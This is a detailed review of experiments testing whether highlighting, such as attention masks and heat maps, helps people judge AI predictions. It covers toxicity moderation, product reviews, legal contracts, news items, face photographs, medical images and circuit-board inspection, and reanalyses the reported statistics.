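| Model alone | 37.5% | – | 39.6% | 22.9% | – |
| Unassisted | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.16 |
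| Full mask only | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.75 |
| Prediction only | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.87 |
| Prediction + full mask | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 9.95 |
| Prediction + partial mask | 52.6% | 51.9% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 10.65 |
| Prediction + keyword mask | 51.8% | 53.1% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.88 |

Carton and colleagues made five comparisons between groups on each of five outcomes, and adjusted the *p*-values because 25 tests usually produce a few false alarms. Five differences remained significant. Seeing the prediction raised agreement by ten points (*p* < 0.001) and slowed people down by 1.7 seconds per comment (*p* = 0.045). Adding the full mask to the prediction saved 1.9 seconds (*p* = 0.032). The full mask without a prediction raised false negatives (*p* = 0.004) and lowered false positives (*p* = 0.034). Accuracy did not differ significantly in any comparison.

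The second phase had no check to screen out careless workers. When Carton and colleagues removed the 22 people with unusually low scores, the slowdown from the prediction was no longer quite significant (*p* = 0.067), but the time saved by the mask was significant (*p* = 0.041).

### What following the model cost

The unassisted group never saw the predictions, so its 43.2% agreement with the model came from coincidence and from clues that both people and the model used. Showing the predictions moved about another tenth of all decisions towards the model. People became more accurate where the model was right and less accurate where it was wrong.

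The table allows a rough check on whether people chose well when they switched to the model's answer. When a person and the model agree, both are right or both are wrong, so the whole gap between their accuracies (54.4% − 37.5% = 16.9 points) comes from the 56.8% of decisions on which they differ. To raise agreement by 10.3 points, people would have to switch to the model's answer in about 18% of those disagreements. If they chose which answers to switch at random, their accuracy would fall by 18% of 16.9, or 3.1 points.

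Accuracy actually fell by 1.9 points. When people also saw the full mask, random switching would have lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, and it fell by 2.0. Both groups did about a point better than random switching, a difference well within chance, and the mask group did no better than the other. This fits Carton and colleagues' conclusion that people were as likely to discard good advice as bad.

The mask also didn't lead people to distrust the model in general, which is easier than judging individual predictions. The model was wrong on 62.5% of these comments, so general distrust alone would have recovered most of the lost accuracy. Yet people agreed with the model almost equally often with and without the full mask. The result therefore can't be explained by a real gain in judgment that extra compliance cancelled out.

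### Why the model did worse than planned

The model's accuracy fell from 50% to 37.5% when the new labels replaced the old ones. Ten raters are too few to place a comment reliably in one of four bands. Suppose 60% of people would call a comment toxic, which puts it in the 50–75% band. Ten randomly chosen raters would put it in the wrong band a third of the time, compared with about 6% for 54 raters.

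The number of comments the model got right fell from 48 to 36. If the comments that changed band were equally likely to land in any of the other three, about 36 of the 96 must have changed. The model would then have lost 18 right answers and gained six. Some of the changes may also reflect a real difference between the two groups of raters, who came from different websites.

Carton and colleagues were right to relabel everything, because reviewing only a classifier's apparent errors can only make it look better. By relabelling the apparent successes too, they found that their classifier was worse than it had seemed. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a later review that covered only apparent errors. It used HateXplain, a widely used set of social-media posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. The classifier seemed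 to get 597 of 1,922 posts wrong, but two researchers reviewed those 597 and found problems with the labels of 335.

The lower accuracy doesn't bias the comparison between the mask and the prediction alone, since both groups saw the same predictions, but it does change what the experiment tested. Carton and colleagues wanted the model to be about as accurate as people, because combining the two could then help most. Instead, the model was 17 points less accurate than the people it advised, and the best simple policy was to ignore it. A mask might be more useful with a model whose advice is worth taking more often.

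### How much the null result rules out

Carton and colleagues chose the number of subjects to give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in accuracy. The 95% confidence interval for each comparison should therefore be roughly 3.5 points either way. Adding the full mask to the prediction lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, so the interval for the change runs from about −3.6 to +3.4. A five-point benefit is therefore unlikely, but the study doesn't rule out the two-point benefit that a fairly informative mask might provide.

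The 240 people who saw a prediction with one of the three masks were, on average, 0.2 points less accurate than the 80 who saw only the prediction. Under the same assumptions, the interval for this difference runs from about −3.1 to +2.6 points, which is slightly narrower than the intervals for the individual masks.

The result is weaker than these intervals suggest, for two reasons. First, the model rated about half the comments nontoxic, and those had little or no highlighting in any version. If a mask helped only on highlighted comments, a gain of six points on those would average out to about three points overall. Second, the intervals cover only the variation between people. Everyone judged the same 96 comments, and a different set might have given a different result.

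The keyword mask results are the strongest evidence against the idea that masks give people insight into a model. The mask's words came from a different classifier, so it could not reliably show what the model had relied on, but it did as well as the full mask on accuracy, agreement and speed. This made it close to the stricter kind of placebo described earlier. Carton and colleagues conclude that a dictionary of toxic words may work as well as a sophisticated method, provided it catches enough of the relevant text. They also warn that they did not choose the comments to distinguish between the three masks, so they could have missed a modest difference.

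### Which errors people made

People who saw only the red highlighting flagged fewer comments than the unassisted group. They missed 35.3% of the toxic comments, compared with 27.6% for the unassisted group, and wrongly flagged 13.3% of the nontoxic ones, compared with 17.9%. The differences went the same way when the highlighting accompanied a prediction, but they were too small to be significant.

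The most likely reason is that the model highlights almost nothing when it predicts that a comment is nontoxic, and readers seem to have taken the absence of red as reassurance. With masks, readers agreed less often with toxic predictions, where they had highlighted words to dispute, and more often with nontoxic ones. Carton and colleagues suggest that readers concentrated on the highlighted text and overlooked toxicity elsewhere.

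Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the ability to tell toxic comments from harmless ones from the willingness to flag. Its sensitivity measure, *d*′, is zero for someone who is guessing and rises as they get better at telling the two apart:

*d*′ = *z*(share of toxic comments caught) − *z*(share of harmless comments flagged),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Calculated from the group averages, *d*′ is 1.51 for the unassisted group and 1.49 with the mask alone. It is 1.48 with the prediction alone and 1.51 with the prediction and the full mask. (The model scores 1.01.) People were thus about equally good at recognising toxicity in every group, and the mask mainly made them more reluctant to flag.

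Whether that is harmful depends on how many of the comments under review are toxic. In the original collection, roughly one in ten was. If the error rates of the unassisted and mask-only groups held for 1,000 such comments, the mask would increase missed attacks from 28 to 35 and reduce wrongful flags from 161 to 120. A platform would benefit unless it considered a missed attack more than about five times as bad as a wrongful flag. If half the comments were toxic, the mask would increase the total number of mistakes. These figures are only illustrations, because the researchers picked the 96 comments partly for being ones the model got wrong, and ordinary comments are probably easier.

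### Is the saved time a benefit?

When people saw the prediction, adding a mask cut the time per comment by 16%, enough to raise an hour's output from about 303 comments to 362. But the unassisted group needed only 10.16 seconds per comment, so most of the saving came from removing a delay that the prediction caused. Carton and colleagues attribute the delay to people stopping to reconcile their own opinion with the model's. On these comments, showing neither the prediction nor the mask would have given a platform at least as much accuracy and about the same speed. This may not hold for ordinary comments, where the model is far more accurate.

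Overall accuracy and agreement didn't change, so people probably didn't save time by accepting the prediction without thinking. The pattern of errors, however, suggests that they read unhighlighted text less carefully. The time saved could reasonably count as a benefit where wrongful flags are the main worry, but it is suspect where missed attacks are.

The payment may have encouraged fast reading. Over 48 comments, a five-point improvement in accuracy was worth about 12 cents, while the 1.9 seconds per comment added up to a minute and a half. Carton and colleagues left attention checks out of this phase because checks would have made people read every word and could have hidden any effect on speed. That was sensible for measuring time, but it may have left subjects with little reason to study the masks.

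### Finding toxic words and judging them

Carton and colleagues suspect that the masks failed because highlighting helps people find toxic words, which is the easy part of the task, but doesn't help them judge how the public will react to those words. Their experiment doesn't test this directly, but several kinds of later evidence support it.

People seem to have different thresholds for calling a post hateful. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that 42.6% of the disagreement between HateXplain's annotators was over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. Highlighting the slur in such a post doesn't help the reader judge how many other people would call it hateful.

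*HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested nearly the reverse of highlighting. To protect moderators from distress, it hid the targets of Korean news comments and, for some participants, also replaced offensive phrases with milder ones. All four groups had an accuracy between 0.75 and 0.80, and participants who saw softened phrases caught slightly more hate speech than the others. If the difficulty had been finding the offensive words, softening them should have made hate speech harder to catch. The evidence is modest, since there were only 80 participants and the visibly softened phrases may have helped them locate the offence.

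*ComplLLM* (2026) tested a remedy that addresses the diagnosed problem more directly. The task was again to predict a consensus, this time whether most people had found a conversation with a chatbot toxic. All 232 participants saw how one demographic group had judged each conversation. When they also saw short written notes on cues that this group tended to miss, their accuracy rose from 49.8% to 60.9%. When they saw a strong model's direct prediction, their accuracy was 48.2%, even though the prediction contained more information about the right answer. The gain from the notes, which told people how others' judgments differ, was much larger than any in the 2020 experiment, though each person judged only 28 conversations.

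### The stated limits

Carton and colleagues acknowledge that their three masks don't represent every kind of highlighting. The masks didn't shade words by importance or mark words that counted against toxicity. The second omission seems more serious because it left nontoxic predictions with almost no visible reasons. Carton and colleagues think a better technique is possible but unlikely to change the outcome, because the three masks had similar results. That may be too pessimistic, since all three masks had both limitations.

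Subjects also saw the comment, the prediction and the mask together, which may have biased them towards the model. Asking them to answer before seeing the prediction and mask might have reduced that bias, but it would have removed most of the chance to save time. The sample was far more toxic than ordinary comments, and the model was far less accurate on it, which probably made people more sceptical than they would be at work. Finally, unlike moderators, who apply written rules, the subjects were untrained and saw the comments without the surrounding conversation.

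### Later tests of highlighting in moderation

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment. Carton's next moderation study, *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), was about delegating work to the model. Other researchers have since tested highlighting on hateful posts, but each study differs from the original in some important way.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, came closest. They showed 283 crowdworkers 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as hateful towards Asian people, half of them wrongly. One group saw only the flag. Another also saw the words that LIME scored as important, and a third saw a reworded tweet that the classifier would not have flagged. Since every prediction was "hate", participants only had to identify false alarms, the kind of error that a mask should make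 easiest to see.

Nguyen and colleagues report no significant gain in accuracy from highlighting over the flag alone. They report that highlighting beat the reworded tweets, but the printed figures are inconsistent. The average accuracies are 47.6% and 46.5%, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation, while the stated effect is a third of a standard deviation. Both groups also did slightly worse than the 50% they would have got by accepting every flag. The classifier had been least confident on these tweets, which may have been too hard for any explanation to help.

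The same study found that highlighting had an emotional benefit, which the 2020 experiment didn't measure. Participants' negative feelings, measured as the sum of six ratings, rose by 1.7 points with highlighting and 3.4 points without an explanation. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that highlighting let people look at a few words without taking in the whole message. If so, this benefit may come from the same partial reading that leads people to miss attacks. The difference was significant (*p* = 0.033), but with five outcomes and three groups, one such result could easily be due to chance.

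The best evidence on speed comes from professionals. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), 25 Snapchat moderators each judged 2,400 posts. A third of the posts came without help, a third with the policy rule they supposedly broke, and a third with coloured tags that marked the relevant words and labelled each phrase's role, such as the target or a dehumanising comparison. Moderators were 1.34 seconds (7.4%) faster per post with the tags, but no faster with the policy rule.

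Calabrese and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy, even on harmless posts tagged as violations or on hateful posts with the wrong words tagged. This makes it less likely that the moderators saved time by trusting the tags blindly. Some said they still had to read the whole post for context.

However, people had made the tags, and the researchers added errors by hand so that 80% of the explanations were right. They did this because the best available model's tags were so poor that they would have obscured the value of good ones. The study therefore shows that experienced moderators can work somewhat faster with mostly accurate highlighting. It doesn't show that they can catch an unreliable model's errors. The time saving is also relative to working without help, and the 2020 experiment found no significant saving in that comparison.

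More recent classifiers still have this problem. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: An Explainability-Driven Analysis of Harmful Content Detection*, trained one that was right on 94% of 4,000 news comments, but 118 of the 314 comments it flagged as toxic, more than a third, were false alarms. In the examples they examined, false alarms often rested on a single politically charged or negative word, while missed attacks had only weak and scattered highlighting. A mask might therefore help with the false alarms and do little for the misses, as in the 2020 experiment, although Dhara and Sheth didn't test this on people.

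### Adding words to the highlighting

Carton and colleagues concluded that highlighting may fail because it doesn't make clear how the marked words lead to the suggested answer. Some participants in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake-review detection, made a similar point. They liked highlighting for a quick look but suggested marking fewer words and adding notes on why those words mattered.

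Written explanations can help, but only if they are good. In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) had 454 crowdworkers choose among four moderation actions for 30 posts, many of them subtle. Explanations of the implied stereotype raised accuracy from 61.8% to 66.5% when experts wrote them. Those written by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model of the time, were right about only 60% of the subtly toxic posts and left accuracy at 61.8%. Both kinds added more than four seconds to a typical decision of 10.6 seconds, whereas the masks in the 2020 experiment saved time but did not improve accuracy.

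Wrong written reasoning can also be more persuasive than wrong highlighting. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), where people judged tutoring decisions, written reasoning significantly increased overreliance, but highlighting did not.

The form of the text also matters. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked people to report illegal posts under the correct provision of German law. When the AI was wrong, 46.0% chose the right provision if they saw one suggestion with a reason, compared with 74.0% if they saw arguments for and against several provisions. When the AI was right, the figures were 86.7% and 82.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The second design did not show which answer the AI preferred, so part of its advantage may come from leaving out the prediction.

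## Experiments in which masks made no difference or did harm

Highlighting has also failed to help people with product reviews, legal contracts, news items, photographs and medical images. The researchers mostly used feature attributions calculated from gradients or by altering the input, rather than attention weights. These experiments are therefore better evidence about how people use highlighting than about attention weights.

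### Reviews with a confidence score

Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for three tasks, including the beer reviews on which highlighting almost certainly had no useful benefit. For the beer and book reviews, the model was a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and LIME chose the words to highlight. Everyone who received advice also saw the model's confidence. (The third task, law-school questions, used written explanations.)

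They tried four kinds of highlighting on the reviews:

- words that supported the predicted answer
- words that supported either answer, in two colours
- an adaptive display, which marked words for both answers only when the model's confidence was below its median
- the adaptive display with phrases that one of the researchers had picked by hand

None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over the confidence score alone. Bansal and colleagues added hand-picked phrases because some automatic highlighting had confused people in a pilot. These clearer phrases didn't significantly help either, so poor highlighting is probably not the main reason for the lack of improvement.

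The confidence score left little for the highlighting to do. When the researchers divided the 50 beer reviews at the median confidence of 89.2%, seven of the model's eight errors fell in the less confident half. A person who accepted every prediction in the confident half would get 24 of those 25 reviews right. If they judged the other 25 alone, with the 82% accuracy of the unassisted group, they would reach 89% overall. That is the same accuracy as people achieved when they saw the prediction and its confidence. (The calculation assumes that the less confident half is no harder for people than the rest.)

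Highlighting only the words that supported the model's prediction raised people's accuracy on the beer reviews where the model was right and lowered it where the model was wrong. On the book reviews, however, it raised accuracy on wrong predictions by 5% compared with showing the confidence score alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the model's mistakes on books were obvious to people, who then learned to rely on it less. Each result for wrong predictions comes from only eight reviews, so the choice of reviews could also explain the difference between the beer and book results.

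Highlighting words for both answers seemed to make wrong advice less persuasive, perhaps because it marked both the good opening and the bad ending of a mixed review. The adaptive display also reduced agreement with low-confidence predictions. Neither change significantly raised overall accuracy, since a person who doubts the model still has to find the right answer. Even so, 70% of participants who saw the hand-picked phrases on the beer reviews found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score.

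### Contracts, where the model found the right passage

Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, looked for a task on which people might need help. Of 53 datasets for research on explanations, they recommended only four as realistic, demanding and important enough. They chose one in which people decide whether a non-disclosure agreement supports a claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.

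The participants had degrees in administration or law and worked in legal jobs. The model, a fine-tuned Flan-T5 language model with three billion parameters, was right on 88.7% of the test set. People had up to seven minutes per claim and could choose to see the model's prediction and confidence before answering. In one condition, they then saw the agreement again with the most important 5%, 10% or 20% of its words highlighted, and answered a second time. A gradient method produced the importance scores, but the display resembled a soft-attention mask with a cutoff.

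| Condition | People right when the model was right | People right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence on request | 76.0% | 28.1% |
| With an assigned role and a "don't know" option | 77.3% | 14.3% |
| With feedback as well | 84.2% | 26.9% |
| With feedback and highlights | 87.0% | 14.8% |
| With feedback and influential training examples | 86.3% | 15.4% |

The fairest test of the highlights compares them with feedback alone. With highlights, accuracy rose by three points where the model was right and fell by twelve where it was wrong. The twelve-point fall depends on very few decisions. Each condition had about 220 decisions, and the percentages match 7 right answers out of 26 without highlights and 4 out of 27 with them. The 14.3% in another condition without highlights also shows how much these figures vary. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that highlights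 help people catch errors, and only weak evidence that they do harm.

The model was also too good for this experiment to test how people use unreliable advice. In every condition, people scored at least 9.5 points below the model on F1, so they would have done better to accept all its predictions. When they could choose whether to see the prediction, they looked at it for only 3.3 to 3.8 of their six claims on average.

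A second, smaller experiment suggests why highlights failed to expose errors. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues gave 43 people only claims that the model had apparently got wrong, and warned them that it was probably mistaken. Participants often said that the highlights helped them find the relevant part of the agreement. The model had evidently found the right passage but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. A mask can then help a reader find the passage faster, but it gives them no reason to reject the answer.

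These participants had an F1 score of only 34.2%, and five disputed the feedback. One of the researchers then reread 29 of the examples and changed the labels of 11. On those 29, the participants' score rose from 34.9% to 79.4%, and the model's from 0% to 27.3%. The participants' increase is probably inflated, because the researcher changed a label only after agreeing with a participant's reasoning. But the model's higher score means some of its apparent errors were correct predictions, so the main experiment may have overstated overreliance.

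Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues also gave the highlights to other language models and asked them to flag the wrong predictions. This test is useful because a program doesn't skip the highlights to save effort. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, caught 17.5% of the errors without highlights and 15.0% with them. A fine-tuned Llama 2, an older model from Meta, caught 10.0% without them and 5.0% with them. The test set seems to have contained about 40 errors, so these differences are one or two predictions. The highlights evidently gave these models little useful information, although a current model might do better.

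### News items that readers could not check

For a master's thesis at Leiden University, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, Yao (2026) asked 70 people to judge whether 25 short news items were true or fake. They answered before and after seeing advice from a classifier that was right on 15 of the 25 items. Each person saw five items in each of five conditions, one of which had no advice.

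The highlighting came from SHAP, a feature-attribution method that divides a model's score among the words of the text. One colour marked words that pushed the model towards "true" and another marked words that pushed it towards "fake", with stronger shading for larger effects. The masks in the toxicity experiment had neither shading by importance nor marks for opposing evidence. Adding both made almost no difference here:

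| | Prediction only | Prediction and highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Agreement when the model was right | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| Agreement when it was wrong | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| Switched to the model's answer when it was wrong | 32.1% | 32.9% |
| Average rise in confidence, out of 100 | 5.1 | 8.1 |

The differences on wrong predictions amount to one decision out of 140. Allowing for chance, highlighting could have lowered agreement with wrong predictions by as much as roughly eight percentage points or raised it by as much as nine. Accuracy started at about 75% and fell in both conditions after people saw the advice. Their confidence rose more with highlighting, but Yao did not test whether chance could explain the difference.

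Yao also tried revealing the highlights three at a time. People then switched to wrong answers in 22.1% of cases instead of 32.9%, but the difference was inconclusive, and the median time on the advice screen rose from 4.0 to 7.8 seconds. When warned that the model might fail on satire or unfamiliar events, people agreed less often with wrong advice (52.1% against 58.6%), but also less often with right advice (87.6% against 94.3%). This looks more like general distrust than better judgment, though these differences could also be due to chance.

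Highlighting may have been poorly suited to the task. One item claimed that Hurricane Helene was caused by geoengineering. Readers need outside facts to judge such a claim, and highlighting words in the text doesn't provide them. Yao acknowledges that some items may have required background knowledge or checking sources.

### Good, faulty and random heat maps

A mask can expose an unreliable prediction only if people react to signs that the prediction has a poor basis. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested whether people do this in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* by deliberately showing them bad heat maps. They recruited 1,058 crowdworkers to guess ages from photographs of faces. The model was roughly as accurate as earlier human guesses from the same collection, and the researchers used equal numbers of photographs where the model had been more accurate and where the earlier guesses had been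 more accurate.

Everyone who received advice saw predictions from the same model, sometimes with one of three heat maps:

- The **good** map came from that model and mostly marked the eyes, wrinkles and mouth.
- The **faulty** map came from another model, trained on photographs whose background brightness gave away the person's age. It often marked the background.
- The **random** map marked an arbitrary area near the edge of the photograph.

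| Group | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Unassisted | 10.0 |
| Model alone | 8.5 |
| Prediction only | 8.4 |
| Prediction and good map | 8.0 |
| Prediction and faulty map | 8.5 |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 |
| Prediction from "Pat the AI", with a robot picture | 8.0 |

Seeing the model's prediction helped people, but no map significantly changed their accuracy or how closely they followed the model. A name and a picture of a robot worked as well as the good map. People rated the good maps 5.37 out of 7 for how reasonable they seemed, the faulty maps 5.05 and the random maps 4.71. Some people noticed the problem but used the predictions anyway. One worker with random maps wrote that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

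That worker chose sensibly. The bad maps accompanied predictions from a good model, so rejecting a prediction because of its map would probably have led to a worse guess. The experiment shows that people give little weight to a map, even an absurd one, but it doesn't show that this causes them to make errors.

The result doesn't exclude a small benefit. Based on the published intervals, the good map could have reduced the average error by as much as 1.2 years or increased it by 0.4, compared with the prediction alone. Chu and colleagues calculated a 93% chance of detecting a one-year difference, but they counted guesses instead of people. Each worker made about ten guesses, and a worker who guesses too high once will tend to do so again, so the true chance was lower. The maps didn't save time. Workers took 5.9 seconds per photograph with the good map and 5.2 with the prediction alone.

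### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a bad explanation map accompanies a bad prediction. Clinicians in 13 American states each saw six AI predictions about patients with respiratory failure, and some of the models had been deliberately given a systematic bias. *Study: AI model explanations fail to combat bias* (OR Manager, 2023) reports that there were 457 participants, half of whom also saw image-based explanations.

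The biased models seriously lowered the clinicians' performance, and the explanations did not help them recover. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations clearly marked irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The experiment therefore met the conditions under which masks are supposed to help, since the explanations showed the models' bad grounds to readers with medical training.

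One possible reason is that highlighting shows which region influenced the model, but not which property of that region. A clinician who sees a highlighted bone still has to work out that its density influenced the model's diagnosis, and then that it shouldn't have. The trial used case descriptions, so clinicians with a real patient might look more carefully, or have less time to look.

Highlighting adds little to a good medical model either. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map, which averages gradients over several slightly noisy copies of the image. The increase from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, and some of it could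 be due to practice, because the heat maps came last. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, so there is little reliable clinical evidence.

### Judging labels on photographs

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 lay participants directly whether an image classifier's labels were right. Each person saw 40 photographs with the classifier's label and confidence, and accepted or rejected each label. Ten of the photographs served only to check that people were following the instructions, so the results come from the other 30. About half the participants judged photographs from ImageNet, which covers 1,000 categories of objects and animals, and the others judged photographs of dogs labelled by breed. By design, the classifier was wrong on two thirds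 of the 30 photographs, and the researchers had slightly altered half of the misclassified ones to fool it.

About 30 people per group saw nothing more, and others also saw one of these explanations:

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heat map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heat map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heat map that ignored the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
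| Three similar photographs with that label | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the small part of an image that best supports the predicted label. On dog images, people were five points less accurate with it than with the confidence score alone. The difference was statistically significant (*p* < 0.024), but with ten pairs of methods to compare, the evidence of harm is suggestive at best. On ImageNet, groups of this size were large enough to reliably reveal only differences of nearly six points or more.

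Heat maps failed because they tended to mark the main object whether the label was right or wrong, a problem that also applies to attention masks. On dogs, they usually marked a broad area of the body without singling out any feature that distinguished breeds. With the altered dog photographs, adding any explanation tended to make people accept the wrong label.

The researchers then reweighted the results for unaltered photographs to match how often easy and hard ones occur in practice. After this adjustment, accuracy on ImageNet was 84.8% with the confidence score alone and as high as 88.8% with a heat map. But people also did well with the map that didn't depend on the classifier, so the gain doesn't show that people benefited from seeing what the classifier relied on. People with that map also rejected more labels, which helped them catch the classifier's errors. On dogs, a rule that accepted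 every label above a fixed confidence level was right 81.1% of the time, compared with about 76% for people who had the confidence score, with or without a heat map.

Designers often choose between heat maps by measuring how well they overlap with a hand-drawn box around the object. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen found that these scores correlated only weakly with how well people did using the maps (between −0.12 and 0.22). Familiarity with the method may not help much either. Five machine-learning researchers who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%, while six who saw similar photographs averaged 76.7%, but these groups are too small to settle the question.

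*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) also used a placebo explanation as a control, but in a house-price task rather than image recognition. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen summarise the study as finding that feature attributions were of marginal use and sometimes made people perform worse. Dinu and colleagues argue that researchers often define interpretability in their own way and fail to control for other influences, which makes their results hard to compare or repeat.

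### A broader claim about attention

Of these researchers, Akula and Zhu draw the broadest conclusion and have the least evidence for it. They divided 180 psychology students into nine groups. Five groups saw heat maps of bird photographs, three saw other kinds of explanation, and one saw only the classifier's predictions. The students then judged which images the classifier would get right. Akula and Zhu call success at this task "reliance", but the students did not have to identify any birds with the classifier's help.

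The paper reports that none of the five heat maps differed significantly from the predictions alone, but gives no figures for this result. With 20 students per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so it would probably have missed a moderate benefit. In a further test over several sessions, people with heat maps improved less than those without explanations, but there were only eight participants.

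The students' opinions were clearer. They rated the heat maps between 1.1 and 3.4 out of 9 for usefulness, sufficiency and level of detail, and the other explanations between 6.0 and 8.1. Two of the other methods also did significantly better on the main measure. One named concepts that had influenced the prediction, such as stripes, and the other showed what change to the image would have produced a different answer. This suggests that the students could learn something about the classifier from an explanation, but that heat maps were a poor way to teach them. The result doesn't justify the paper's title, *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, because the classifier had no attention component.

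### The pooled evidence

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each effect as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference in performance divided by its standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. A *g* of 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. They compared people working with AI both with people working alone and with whichever of the two did better alone:

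| Experiments | Against the better of the two | Against people alone |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | 0.64 |
| With explanations | −0.25 | 0.62 |
| Without explanations | −0.21 | 0.65 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | 0.74 |
| People better than AI | 0.46 | 0.40 |

AI usually helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Whether people saw explanations made no significant difference. The relative skill of people and AI mattered far more, and the combination usually beat both only where people alone were better than the AI alone.

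Vaccaro and colleagues' evidence does not justify putting less emphasis on masks, although they suggest that researchers may wish to put less emphasis on explanations in general. They pooled all kinds of explanation and mostly compared different experiments, which also differed in task, model and participants. The 95% intervals for the results with and without explanations each extend about 0.2 (in units of *g*) either side of the average. If people's scores have a standard deviation of ten points, a *g* of 0.2 is two points of accuracy, about as much as a fairly informative mask might add.

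How the combinations compared with the better partner also varied widely, and chance accounted for only about 2% of that variation. The true effects had a standard deviation of about 1.1, so a new experiment could plausibly produce an effect anywhere from −2.4 to 1.9, and the average is a poor guide to any particular design.

Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong to illustrate the role of skill. The AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI on fake hotel reviews, which was worse than the AI alone. They scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI on photographs of birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

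Masks are supposed to provide that ability, so they may add least where people already combine their own judgment well with a model's. But people who are more accurate than a model do not always benefit from its advice. In both the toxicity experiment and Yao's, the model's advice left such people's accuracy unchanged or slightly lower. The researchers in both experiments had deliberately included extra cases that the model got wrong, which may have made its advice less useful than it would be in practice.

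## Experiments in which masks helped, and what sets them apart

The strongest evidence that heat maps can help people use a model's advice comes from factory workers inspecting circuit boards. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, ran one experiment with these workers and another with radiologists who read chest X-rays. All participants saw a score from the model, and some, chosen at random, also saw a heat map. The maps made both professions more accurate, but only the factory workers became better at catching the model's errors.

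### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

In 2021, workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, approved or rejected photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. They could compare each photograph with a picture of a faultless board. The model scored each photograph from 0 to 100. The instructions said that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the model could make mistakes. The heat map coloured the places where a board seemed to differ from a faultless one, for instance because a component was missing.

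In 2024, radiologists in the United States judged 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lung lesion (a patch of abnormal tissue). The score worked in the same way, and the map coloured the regions most relevant to it.

The main measure was balanced accuracy. For the boards, this is the average of the percentage of faultless boards approved and the percentage of defective boards rejected. Someone who approved every board would score 50%.

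| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Seconds per image | 5.0 | 4.9 | 10.7 | 10.3 |

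With maps, the factory workers followed more correct predictions and overruled more wrong ones, so their decisions didn't improve just because they followed the model more often. If they behaved the same way with a model that was right half the time, the maps would still raise the share of correct decisions by almost eight percentage points. The same calculation for the radiologists gives a gain of only 1.4 points. Their decisions improved mainly because they followed the model more often and the model was usually right.

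Neither model was unreliable. Judging by the published accuracy figures, the factory model was wrong on only five of the 200 boards and the medical model on five of the 50 X-rays, each with two missed faults and three false alarms. The factory workers' overruling rates match 126 of 130 decisions with maps and 95 of 110 without, so the evidence that maps helped them catch errors comes from five boards.

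Over the 200 boards, a typical worker with maps made about ten more correct decisions than one without. Only about half a decision of that gain came from overruling wrong predictions, so the maps mostly helped workers confirm good advice. Workers who saw only the score found fewer defects than the model did alone (82.0% against 92.9%), presumably because they sometimes saw a low score, couldn't find the fault and approved the board.

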